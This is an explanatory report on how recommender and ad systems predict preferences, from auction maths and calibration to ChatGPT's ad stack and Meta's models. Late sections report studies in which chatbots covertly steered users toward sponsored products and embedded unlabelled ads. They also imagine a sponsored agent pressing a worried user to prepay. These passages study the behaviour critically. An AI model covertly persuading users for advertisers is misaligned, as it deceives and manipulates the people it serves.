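### What happens to real people

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people, rather than bots, on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, a "slanted" recommender offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while a "balanced" one offered two from each side.

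The slanted menu changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random from the menus would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the narrower choice alone could account for the change. People's opinions hardly moved, apart from shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 among some conservatives and moderates in one experiment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers made some people watch increasingly extreme videos, and this had no substantial effect either.

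But the sessions averaged 23 minutes, and a taste can take years to form. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, describes a YouTube test of more varied recommendations whose benefits were still growing after four months. When Pandora, a music service, changed how many adverts it played, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

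Of the field experiments, the one on X comes closest to showing a lasting change in preferences. Gauthier and colleagues found that 11.7% of people who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account seven weeks later, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Following an account is a choice about what to see in future, so it is better evidence of a preference than a single click. But some of these people may have always wanted such posts and only learned where to find them, in which case the feed didn't change their preferences.

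A change in the recommender can also cause a lasting change in behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign, and their feeds and engagement were still different after it ended. The paper's evidence suggests that this learning, and not just persuasion or novelty, contributed to the lasting differences. If Marta spent a week watching clips with a visiting cousin, the recommender might still be showing her such clips in the spring, even if she never came to like them more.

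The best evidence that use itself changes what people want is the lasting drop in app use in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. But that drop was in how much people used the apps, so it doesn't show that a recommender can turn a football fan into a follower of celebrity gossip.

### Teachers change tastes too

Some changes of taste are welcome. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A good critic can teach someone to enjoy films that used to bore them, and a music teacher may choose an easy piece because it will prepare a pupil to love a harder one later.

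That teacher would fail Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, because she would have chosen differently if the easy piece had no effect on the pupil's taste. The test identifies influence that a system has learned to use, but it doesn't show whether that influence is bad.

Asking people afterwards doesn't settle whether a change in their preferences was good. If a year of clips makes Marta love clips, she will rate them highly, and her survey answers will look like a success. Asking her beforehand doesn't settle it either, because she can't say whether she wants to become a lover of fado, the Portuguese song tradition, until she has heard enough of it to know what she might love about it.

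It may be more useful to ask whether Marta would accept the method if she understood it. She might well agree to one fado song a week, chosen because people with similar tastes often come to like fado. She would be less likely to agree to a run of posts insulting people she admires, chosen because anger would make her click on posts defending them. Teaching usually still works when the teacher explains the method. An influence that works only while Marta doesn't know about it is much harder to defend, even if she ends up content.

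How easily Marta can change her mind also matters. YouTube's sidebar adapted to new viewing within about 30 videos, but people on X kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed after the ranking was turned off. A site could tell Marta why it is showing her fado and let her stop it with one click. But a system trained for long-run engagement would pick fado over insults only if fado also got more clicks.

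## How do ad systems use predicted preferences?

An ad system predicts behaviour much as a feed does, but it also considers how much advertisers bid. When Marta opens a page with space for an ad, the platform first works out which ads are eligible. According to Social Media Today's summary of Facebook's own explanation, advertisers partly control this by choosing an audience based on characteristics such as age and gender, or past actions such as liking a page, and they can add what they know about their customers. The platform narrows the eligible ads to a shortlist and predicts how likely Marta is to respond to each one. It then combines these predictions with the advertisers' bids in an auction and charges the winner.

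On Facebook or YouTube, one company handles all of these steps, but elsewhere on the web several companies are usually involved. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a typical chain. A website offers ad space through an intermediary, which may attach what it knows about the visitor. An exchange then runs the auction among firms that bid on behalf of advertisers.

### How the lower bid can win

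Suppose two ads reach the auction for Marta's next page view, and both advertisers pay per click.

| | Bid per click | Predicted click probability | Clicks per 1,000 views | Value per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $4 | 1% | 10 | $40 |
| Ad B | $2 | 3% | 30 | $60 |

Ad B wins, although ad A's advertiser bid twice as much. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. B's advertiser has to match A's $40 per thousand views. With 30 clicks expected from those views, the advertiser pays $40 / 30, or about $1.33 a click.

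Under this rule, B's advertiser has no reason to bid less than the $2 a click is worth to it, because any bid above $1.33 wins at the same price and any bid below $1.33 loses. Many exchanges now charge winners their full bid instead, so advertisers there try to bid less than a click is worth to them, but the predictions matter just as much.

Suppose that A's true click probability is 2%. A is then worth $80 per thousand views and should have won, paying $60 / 20 = $3 a click. Because of the error, the platform collects $40 instead of $60, and the space goes to an advertiser who values it $20 less. The mistake is also hard to discover because A's ad never ran, so there are no clicks to correct the prediction.

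The same error would do no harm in a feed sorted only by click probability, because the order would stay the same. B's 3% ranks above A's chance whether that is 1% or 2%. In an auction, the predicted probabilities themselves have to be accurate. They also have to be roughly accurate in feeds that add up several predictions, as X's does.

### Keeping the numbers honest

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that people click about 3% of the ads to which it gives a 3% chance. Calibration is separate from ranking ability. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) describes a correction that changes only the calibration. It divides the model's raw score z by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

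p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 1.2, predictions of 1% and 3% become 2.1% and 5.2%. The order stays the same, but the second ad's predicted click probability is now about 2.5 times the first's, instead of three times.

Some errors cancel out. If the model halved every click probability, A would be worth $20 and B $30, so B would still win and still pay $1.33. But advertisers can also pay for views or other actions, as Meta's *Bidding* explains, so the error can change who wins. An advertiser offering $50 per thousand views should lose to B's $60 but would beat B's mistaken value of $30. Errors also cause problems after the auction. Liu (2026) notes in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* that software for spreading out an advertiser's budget compares predicted clicks with actual ones.

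Liu tested the common remedy of continually correcting a model with the latest clicks. The data covered 40 million ad views over ten days in 2014. Corrections based on the previous six hours made calibration worse in about a third of cases, probably because those hours weren't typical of the day that followed. Using twelve hours did much less harm. In a simulated second-price auction, the corrections changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%, so recalibrating a reasonably good model may not be worth much.

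Larger errors can arise after the model has made its predictions. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft model that predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search. Its average calibration error was under 2 percentage points when it scored the ads, but about 8 points among the ads that reached the auction. The model was the same, but filters had removed some ads using other information, and the remaining ads were less relevant than the model had predicted.

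The researchers fitted a correction to only the surviving ads. In a 20-day live test on Microsoft's search ads in two regions, this cut the error before the auction by 60% and 71%. The share of searches with ads fell by 3.1% and 9.2%, people clicked a larger share of the ads they saw, and revenue did not change significantly.

A correction to the predicted probabilities can't be permanent, because it changes which ads win, and those are the ads it has to fit. McMahan and Muralidharan proved in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012) that in some cases no fixed rule for turning scores into probabilities is calibrated on the ads it selects.

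### What the platform knows about buyers

Most advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, and most purchases happen outside the platform. Ad systems still start with the platform's own records. Meta (2025) trains its largest ad model, GEM, on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts, along with attributes such as age and location. The celebrity clips Marta watches at midnight could therefore affect which ads she sees.

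Advertisers also supply data about their customers. A shop can put a piece of the platform's code, often called a pixel, on its website to report who bought something, or send the reports from its own servers. The platform matches these reports to accounts and uses them as training examples. An advertiser can also upload a customer list and ask for a lookalike audience, a group of other users who resemble those customers. If a language school uploads 2,000 past students, the platform might pick out Marta because her viewing resembles theirs, even if she has never heard of the school.

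Privacy limits have removed many of these links. Since 2021, Apple has required apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. When someone refuses, the platform often can't tell that the person who saw an ad in one app later bought the product in another. It may get only delayed totals for a whole campaign, which show that an ad worked but not which people it worked on. European users can also choose less personalised ads on Meta's services. Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to that option could significantly reduce its European revenue.

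### From a click to a purchase

Platforms usually predict a purchase in two steps:

P(purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase if clicked)

The second step is difficult because people click for different reasons. On Meta's platforms, tapping a button that led to the advertiser's site and liking or commenting on the ad both counted as clicks, but *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that people who tapped the button were almost four times as likely to buy as people who only liked or commented.

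Suppose 8% of button taps and 2% of social clicks lead to a purchase, but a simple model uses a 5% purchase rate for every click.

| | Click probability | Share of clicks that are button taps | Predicted purchases per 10,000 views | Actual purchases per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad C | 2% | 80% | 10 | 13.6 |
| Ad D | 2.5% | 20% | 12.5 | 8 |

At equal bids per purchase, D wins even though C should. The predicted total of 22.5 purchases is close to the actual 21.6, so an engineer who checked only the average would miss the problem. A real model uses more information about each ad than this one does, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in Meta's model.

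Meta now predicts the two kinds of click separately, multiplies each by its own purchase rate, and adds the results. In a live test, this raised conversions per click by 2.8%. Showing fewer ads that attract likes would be enough to raise that measure, but the company's main business metrics also rose by 0.98% across several launches.

### Late purchases and returned ones

People may buy days or weeks after they click an ad. If a model counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer, it will underestimate how often people buy products they take time to choose. But if developers wait for complete records before training the model, it will learn from data that is weeks old.

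Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, break the early figures into two parts:

purchase rate so far = eventual purchase rate × share of purchases that have arrived

Suppose a pizza ad and a sofa ad each get 10,000 clicks and 100 purchases within a day, a rate of 1%. If all the pizza buyers have bought by then, the pizza ad's eventual rate is also 1%. If only a quarter of the sofa buyers have, the sofa ad's eventual rate is 4%. The first day's counts are the same in both cases, so the model needs separate evidence about how long buyers take.

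Newly arrived purchases provide that evidence, but they can also be misleading. If the sofa company ran a huge campaign a week ago, many of today's purchases will come from week-old clicks, even if most buyers decide sooner. Li and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many purchases each earlier group of clicks should eventually produce. In a live test on Kwai, Kuaishou's international app, their method raised advertising revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%.

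Some purchases also come back. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, used advertising data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, to predict purchases that customers keep:

P(kept purchase) = P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund if purchased))

If 5% of the people who click on a dress buy it and 40% of those buyers return it, 3% of clickers keep it. If 4% of clickers buy a second dress and 10% of those buyers return it, 3.6% keep it, so the second dress moves ahead of the first. In the Taobao data, products with higher purchase rates generally had fewer refunds, but refunds rose again among products with the highest purchase rates.

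Refunds are unusually useful evidence for a preference model because they show what buyers thought of a purchase after more time to judge it. The evidence is incomplete, though, because people keep many things they regret buying.

### Software that sets the bids

Few advertisers now decide what to bid for each click. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey, describes how an advertiser instead states a goal and some limits, such as "as many sign-ups as possible at an average of no more than $40 each". Software, often the platform's own, converts these into a bid for every view. In the simplest version:

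bid per view = m × target cost × predicted chance of a sign-up

The multiplier m starts at 1. If Marta has a 0.1% chance of signing up, the language school bids 1 × $40 × 0.001 = 4 cents to show her one ad. Because winners in a second-price auction usually pay less than they bid, the average cost per sign-up may be only $30, so the software can raise m to win more views. If the average rises above $40, the software lowers m. According to *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for such software, real systems typically update these settings periodically, for example every 30 minutes.

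The multiplier can correct an error that is proportionally the same for everyone, but not errors that differ between people. If all the model's predictions are twice as high as they should be, the school overpays at first and the software then halves m. If the model predicts twice Marta's true chance and half her neighbour's, the average cost may look fine even though the school is spending its money on the wrong person.

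Automated bidding makes the preference model much more influential. An advertiser who once targeted women aged 25 to 40 interested in travel may now supply only a budget and a performance target, and the model determines who sees the ads. Automated bidding can also create a conflict of interest, because the same company sells the ad space and bids for the advertiser. *PlatformBid* allows for an explicit rule that the platform's total revenue must not fall below what an existing bidding strategy would earn.

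### Who will buy, and who needs the ad?

The people most likely to buy after seeing an ad would often have bought without it. Suppose Marta is one of 1,000 people who have half-completed the language school's sign-up form, and her cousin is one of 1,000 who have never heard of the school.

| | Sign-ups without the ad | Sign-ups with the ad | Sign-ups caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's group | 600 | 610 | 10 |
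| Her cousin's group | 10 | 40 | 30 |

A model that predicts who will sign up strongly favours Marta's group. If the school pays $40 for every sign-up that follows an ad, it spends $24,400 on that group and gains ten students, at $2,440 each. It spends $1,600 on the cousin's group and gains thirty, at about $53 each. The platform's reports would show a cost of $40 per sign-up for both groups.

An advertiser can measure an ad's effect on purchases by randomly preventing some eligible people from seeing it and comparing the two groups' purchases. Meta calls this a Lift test. An ordinary A/B test of two ads can't measure this effect because it has no group without ads. The delivery system may also send the two ads to different kinds of people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch and Moakler, 2025) found this problem in a study of 181,890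 A/B tests, but found no meaningful imbalance between the groups in 3,204 Lift tests.

Ads can be credited with far more sales than they cause. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined ads that TikTok bought to attract new users, comparing the number of new users TikTok's records credited to the ads with the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in. In the eight published comparisons, the credited number was too high by 179% to 334%. At the lower end, TikTok credited ads with 279 new users for every 100 they brought in, so about 64% of the credited users would have come anyway.

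Detailed data don't solve the problem without an experiment. *Close Enough?* (2022) examined 1,673 Facebook campaigns that had randomised tests. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median campaign raised conversions by 5%. Estimates that didn't use the random assignment typically missed the experimental result by 57 percentage points, and on average were much too high, even though they drew on richer data than individual advertisers have.

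A system can instead learn to predict the effect itself:

effect = P(purchase if shown the ad) − P(purchase if not shown)

No one can observe how the same person acts both with and without an ad, so the model has to compare similar people who did and didn't get it. The system must therefore withhold the ad from some promising people and show it to some unpromising ones. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, built such a system for LinkedIn's marketing in its own feed. It estimates the probability that a person will act with and without a message, explores uncertain cases, and allocates messages within overall limits. In a live test, LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value rose by 7.2%. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting the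 messages' effects.

Ad platforms have less reason to make this change when advertisers judge them by credited sales. Switching from Marta's group to her cousin's would bring the school three times as many new students, but credited sign-ups would fall from 610 to 40.

### Meta's ad models

Meta has published more than most companies about its current models. Its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is too large to score every ad for every person, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that do the scoring. The smaller models learn partly by reproducing GEM's predictions, which an added component adjusts to more recent outcomes. Meta credited GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2026, the computation used to train GEM had quadrupled in twelve months, according to Meta (2026).

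Another Meta post from that month (2026) explains how the system uses long histories without delaying the page. One model processes thousands of a person's past actions in advance and stores the result as a vector. When the person opens the app, a faster model combines this vector with recent activity and the available ads. Meta found that histories mixing views, clicks and purchases gave better predictions than histories of a single kind of action, so even casual scrolling helps it predict purchases.

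The Adaptive Ranking Model, which Meta described in March 2026, uses about a trillion parameters to choose ads in real time. Meta explains that older models repeated much of the same computation for every pair of person and ad. The new one processes a person's history once per request and reuses the result for all the candidate ads. The system also varies the size of the model it uses for each request, and it responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Since its launch on Instagram in late 2025, it has increased conversions by 3% and the click rate by 5% among the users it targets.

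In July 2026, Meta described a research project called Hierarchical Interest Representation, which tries to infer interests from very few purchases. The system starts with a huge network linking people, ads, advertisers and products through actions such as clicks. If only three people buy folding canoes, there is little data to learn from, so the system groups people and products into broader interests, such as paddling, which have many more connections. During training, it learns to put a wide and a narrow part of the network around the same person in the same group.

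Meta says the project aims to find people with the most "genuine, latent interest" in what a business offers. The company has not yet published any effect on ad performance.

Meta's posts about GEM and the Adaptive Ranking Model don't report how many of the extra conversions the ads caused. If a better model directs more ads to people who were about to buy anyway, credited conversions can rise faster than sales.

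### Whose preferences count in the auction?

McMahan and Muralidharan explain that search auctions aim to maximise the combined value to the search engine and the advertiser. The calculation includes the advertiser's bid directly, in dollars, but has no separate term for the ad's value to the person who sees it.

The person's preferences do have some influence through the predictions. If B's click probability were 6% instead of 3%, B would pay about 67 cents a click instead of $1.33, so advertisers pay less to reach people who are likely to respond. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* argues that advertisers, publishers and users all benefit, because people see the ads most relevant to them. This is true to the extent that people click on ads for things they will be glad they found.

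Platforms can also add a term for quality. On Meta, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated chance of the desired action and the ad's quality. Marin Software, which sells advertising tools, says that quality includes feedback from people who view or hide the ad. In a simplified version, the platform might deduct $3 for every person it expects to hide an ad. If ten people in a thousand would hide A, its corrected value falls from $80 to $50, and B wins with $60. The platform has to choose the $3 figure, as it does the weights in a feed's ranking formula.

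Suppose the language school offers $40 per sign-up, with a 0.1% chance that Marta signs up, and a celebrity gossip app offers $3 per installation, with a 2% chance that she installs it. The app wins because its offer is worth an expected $60 per thousand views, compared with $40 for the school's. Learning Portuguese might be worth thousands of dollars to Marta, but that affects the result only if it makes her more likely to sign up, improves the ad's quality score, or lets the school earn enough from her to bid more.

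## How are ads chosen from conversations with AI assistants?

Marta's viewing history helped the gossip app outbid the language school. An AI assistant can also learn about her from what she tells it. Suppose she tells ChatGPT that she is moving to Lisbon in the spring and wants to learn Portuguese first. She can manage fifteen minutes a day and $20 a month, and she is worried because she gave up on her last course. That one message contains a goal, two constraints and a fear that months of midnight clicks would not have revealed.

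OpenAI began testing ads beside conversations with its assistant, ChatGPT, in the United States on 9 February 2026. It has since said more than its rivals about how it chooses the ads.

### From a message to an ad

OpenAI described the system on 21 October 2026 in an engineering post, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, and looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. This approximate search avoids comparing Marta's message with every ad, but it can miss a good match.

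A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and nominates ads. It reads several turns of the conversation, as Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The earlier turns matter because Marta's latest message might be "are there any cheaper ones?", which doesn't identify a product on its own.

The system then checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Filters apply the targeting and policy rules, keep campaigns within their budgets and remove duplicates. An auction, rather than the language model, determines which ad appears and what it costs. The system can suppress an ad at the last check if it is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. The ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

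OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and second-price. A simple version with invented numbers would multiply each bid by a relevance score:

| Ad | Bid per click | Relevance, from 0 to 1 | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language school | $3 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| Lisbon travel agency | $5 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Celebrity gossip app | $6 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

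The school wins and pays 2.00 / 0.9, or about $2.22 a click, just enough to match the travel agency's score. The gossip app now comes last because it has nothing to do with what Marta asked.

The result depends on how much weight the system gives relevance. If it multiplied bids by the square root of relevance, which shrinks the differences in relevance between ads, the travel agency would win by 3.16 to 2.85. OpenAI says it aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but that aim doesn't specify the weight.

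OpenAI now says it predicts outcomes as well as relevance. In February, it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that when several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant one would appear first. By November, its help page referred to "expected relevance and outcomes". Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or ask the system to look for people likely to buy. By the end of August, most campaigns were charged per click or optimised for an outcome, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

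ChatGPT's ad system has therefore come to resemble older ad systems. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*, reported on 10 November that OpenAI was replacing two kinds of manual bid cap with targets for average cost, much like the goals advertisers give automated bidding software elsewhere.

### What advertisers supply and what they get back

An advertiser supplies a headline, a description, an image and a link. It can also write a "context hint" describing conversations where its product might be useful. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, gives the hint's limit as 280 characters. The language school might write "adults preparing to move to Portugal who have little time to study". The hint guides the matching but doesn't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation.

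Advertisers can also target places and use custom audiences, and some can list phrases they want to avoid. They may buy through outside software, but OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that its own system makes all the delivery decisions. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also modify headlines, resize images and translate text to make an ad more relevant.

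In return, advertisers get totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions. OpenAI says they never get people's chats, chat histories, memories or personal details.

An advertiser can still learn something from a click. Advertisers write hints for each group of ads, and they can add a tracking code to each link. If the school ran one group of ads for people moving abroad and another for people who had failed a course, the code would show which group's ad a visitor clicked. That would be weak evidence about Marta, because hints are only a guide. A much narrower hint could reveal more, which may be one reason OpenAI has promised safeguards against narrow targeting.

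OpenAI shows ads only on its two cheapest plans, Free and Go. Go costs $8 a month in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI doesn't show ads on accounts that it knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. When the test began, people on the Free plan could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer messages a day.

### Does the system use old conversations?

OpenAI has described the signals behind its ads differently over the year:

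| Date | Signals used to choose ads |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The topic of the current chat, past chats and past interactions with ads |
| End of August 2026 | The current chat and, depending on the country and the user's settings, context from the person's "broader ChatGPT experience" |
| Start of November 2026 | The current chat and, if the person has ads personalisation on, "select signals" from the broader ChatGPT experience |

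The November wording is the latest, and it matches another OpenAI help page, *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, updated around late October. So the system always uses the current chat and uses wider information only when personalisation is on. The August version fits this rule but adds that the position varies by country.

"Broader ChatGPT experience" is vague. The settings OpenAI showed in February were more specific. They had one switch for personalising ads and another for using past chats and memory (the facts ChatGPT stores about a person between conversations). People could also delete the data held about them for ads.

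If Marta switches personalisation off, her message about Lisbon can still bring up an ad for a language school, but it shouldn't affect the ads she sees next month when she asks for a soup recipe.

### A billion dollars and a second chatbot

On 31 August, OpenAI announced that its ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. By late October the ads had reached 89 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

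That is still less than a dollar a year per weekly user. *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (Battelle, 2026) cites a promise of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. With the same number of users, that would be about $83 each, not far below the $96 a year that Go costs.

It's less clear how well the ads work. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that each customer credited to WeightWatchers' ChatGPT ads cost 15.3% less than the company's benchmark for paid search. But some of those customers might have joined anyway, and OpenAI is only now exploring regional experiments with measurement firms. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described data from August in which ads got clicks at a reasonable rate but ran into problems after the click. If people click on ads unrelated to their conversation and then lose interest, a model trained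 on clicks will still learn to favor those ads.

In September, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as agents that businesses sponsor and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Marta could ask the language school's agent how long the lessons are or whether she can pause her subscription, then go to its website. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that the test covers some American advertisers. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and from the person's earlier chat.

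The separation protects what Marta told ChatGPT, but she may well repeat it to the agent, because she wants advice that fits her. If she says she gave up on her last course, the agent could recommend a gentler one, or press her to pay for a year in advance so that she doesn't give up again.

### Meta, Google and the companies without ads

Meta uses what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced the change in October 2025, to start on 16 December. In its example, someone who chats about hiking later sees hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

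When ChatGPT shows Marta an ad for Portuguese lessons below an answer about Portuguese lessons, she can usually guess why. On Instagram, the ad might appear days later between unrelated videos, and she would have more trouble connecting it to something she had told an assistant. The system that already predicts what she'll click would also use her words as an input.

Google shows ads in its AI-written search answers, both in the summaries above ordinary results and in its conversational AI Mode. *LLM Ads Explained* reports that these ads come from campaigns that advertisers already run on Google, and that Microsoft does the same in its Copilot assistant. But in January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced its test, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app.

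Other companies have decided against ads. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried them and dropped them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, though it said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so the promise cost it less than it would have cost a company supporting hundreds of millions of free users.

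### Telling an assistant what you want

OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as learning a language, and explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". If that is right, an ad system could infer Marta's considered interests more accurately from a conversation than from her viewing log.

A request for help, unlike a survey answer, also gives Marta a practical reason to be accurate. If she exaggerates her free time to ChatGPT, she gets a study plan she can't keep to.

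But a typed request may not express a considered wish. People make requests on impulse, on behalf of friends or out of curiosity, and someone who asks about divorce law may be writing a novel. A system that draws on old chats could also keep treating Marta as a student of Portuguese long after the move to Lisbon has fallen through.

The same openness exposes people's weak points. A viewing log might suggest that someone is often up late, but in a conversation she might explain that she can't sleep because she is behind on the rent. An ad for a high-interest loan would be highly relevant to that message, and she might be more likely than most people to click on it.

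OpenAI has rules meant to prevent this. At launch, it barred ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. By October, it was describing safeguards that assess whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and help keep ads out of conversations where the user is emotionally vulnerable.

Such safeguards are easier to apply to topics than to people. Marta's worry about giving up again comes up in an ordinary question about language courses, a natural place for a language school to advertise. A chat about low-calorie recipes might attract an ad for WeightWatchers without counting as a conversation about health. A rule about where ads appear also can't, on its own, stop a worry mentioned in one chat from affecting the ads in a later, harmless one. Whether that happens depends on which "select signals" the system keeps.

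### When the ad is part of the answer

ChatGPT's ads sit below its answers. Researchers have tested what happens when an assistant promotes products within the answer itself.

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies, and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the ads and rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly. When they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and trusted the chatbot less. So people's satisfaction with an answer is a poor test of whether they would accept how the company produced it.

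*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 people picked a book using either a conventional search page or an AI assistant. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When sponsored books were given placement in the search results, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the assistant tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Most people didn't detect the steering, and a "sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce its effect.

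The books were sponsored at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. But choosing a book is low-stakes, and many people would be happy with any of several. Someone choosing a mortgage might check the advice more carefully.

Covert persuasion doesn't always work well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. This result may not carry over to shopping, because people in the study already had views on the policy, while a shopper who asks an assistant for a book wants help forming one.

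None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's current ads, which are labeled and separate from the answer. The experiments are more relevant to Sponsored Agents, where users talk with the advertiser's chatbot. If the result about labels holds there, telling people that an agent is sponsored may do little to protect them.

### Can ads change answers without touching them?

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Separate services, models and code handle the ads, so an advertiser can't pay to have its name inserted in a reply. According to Search Engine Land, Asad Awan, an OpenAI advertising executive, said that the model has no information about whether an ad is on the screen and can't refer to one unless the user asks. Awan also said that OpenAI puts users' trust ahead of value to users, value to advertisers and revenue.

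Critics are more worried about what OpenAI will want in a few years. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that in 2024 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The company changed its mind about having ads after internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, and it could also change its mind about where to put them. The Next Web (2026) argued that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and other content more effectively than anything Google or Meta has tried.

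Ads could also affect answers even if OpenAI keeps all its current rules. Suppose the company tests two versions of ChatGPT on questions like Marta's. The first gives her a complete study plan in one reply. The second gives her a shorter plan and asks whether she'd like to compare courses, which leads to three more replies, each with room for an ad. Neither version has any information about advertisers. If the company keeps whichever version earns more, it will choose the second, and ads will have shaped the answers through selection. Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of effect when they repeatedly kept the best-performing recommenders.

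Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing ads, arguing that even ads kept apart from the answers would create an incentive to maximise time spent with an assistant, when the most helpful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and benefits from the comparison, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument also applies to subscriptions, but less strongly, because a subscriber who gets a complete plan in one reply pays the same and costs less to serve.

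OpenAI can reply that ads pay for a free service for people who can't afford a subscription, and that anyone who stops trusting ChatGPT can easily switch to a rival. In March 2026 it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. These results are encouraging for ads below the answer, but they wouldn't reveal a gradual change in the answers themselves. People can only report losing trust over something they notice, and most participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment didn't notice.

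Outsiders could test part of the claim by putting the same questions to ChatGPT on plans with and without ads and comparing the answers. If answers on the plans with ads consistently favoured advertisers' products, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claim. Matching answers would be evidence against direct influence, but OpenAI could still use the same model on every plan and have chosen it partly for the ad revenue it brings in. To check that, someone would need to see whether ad revenue is among the measures OpenAI uses when deciding to release a new version.

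## Does ad targeting serve or harm the people targeted?

An ad for a Portuguese school could be useful to Marta, who wants to learn the language. She may not know that the school exists, and comparing courses could take her a whole evening. Economists call that effort a search cost, and a well-chosen ad lowers it. Targeting also helps a small school that can't afford television ads, because it can pay to reach just the few people who might enrol. And ads fund services that people use for free.

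### What ads cost Facebook's users

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to the people who see them (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025).

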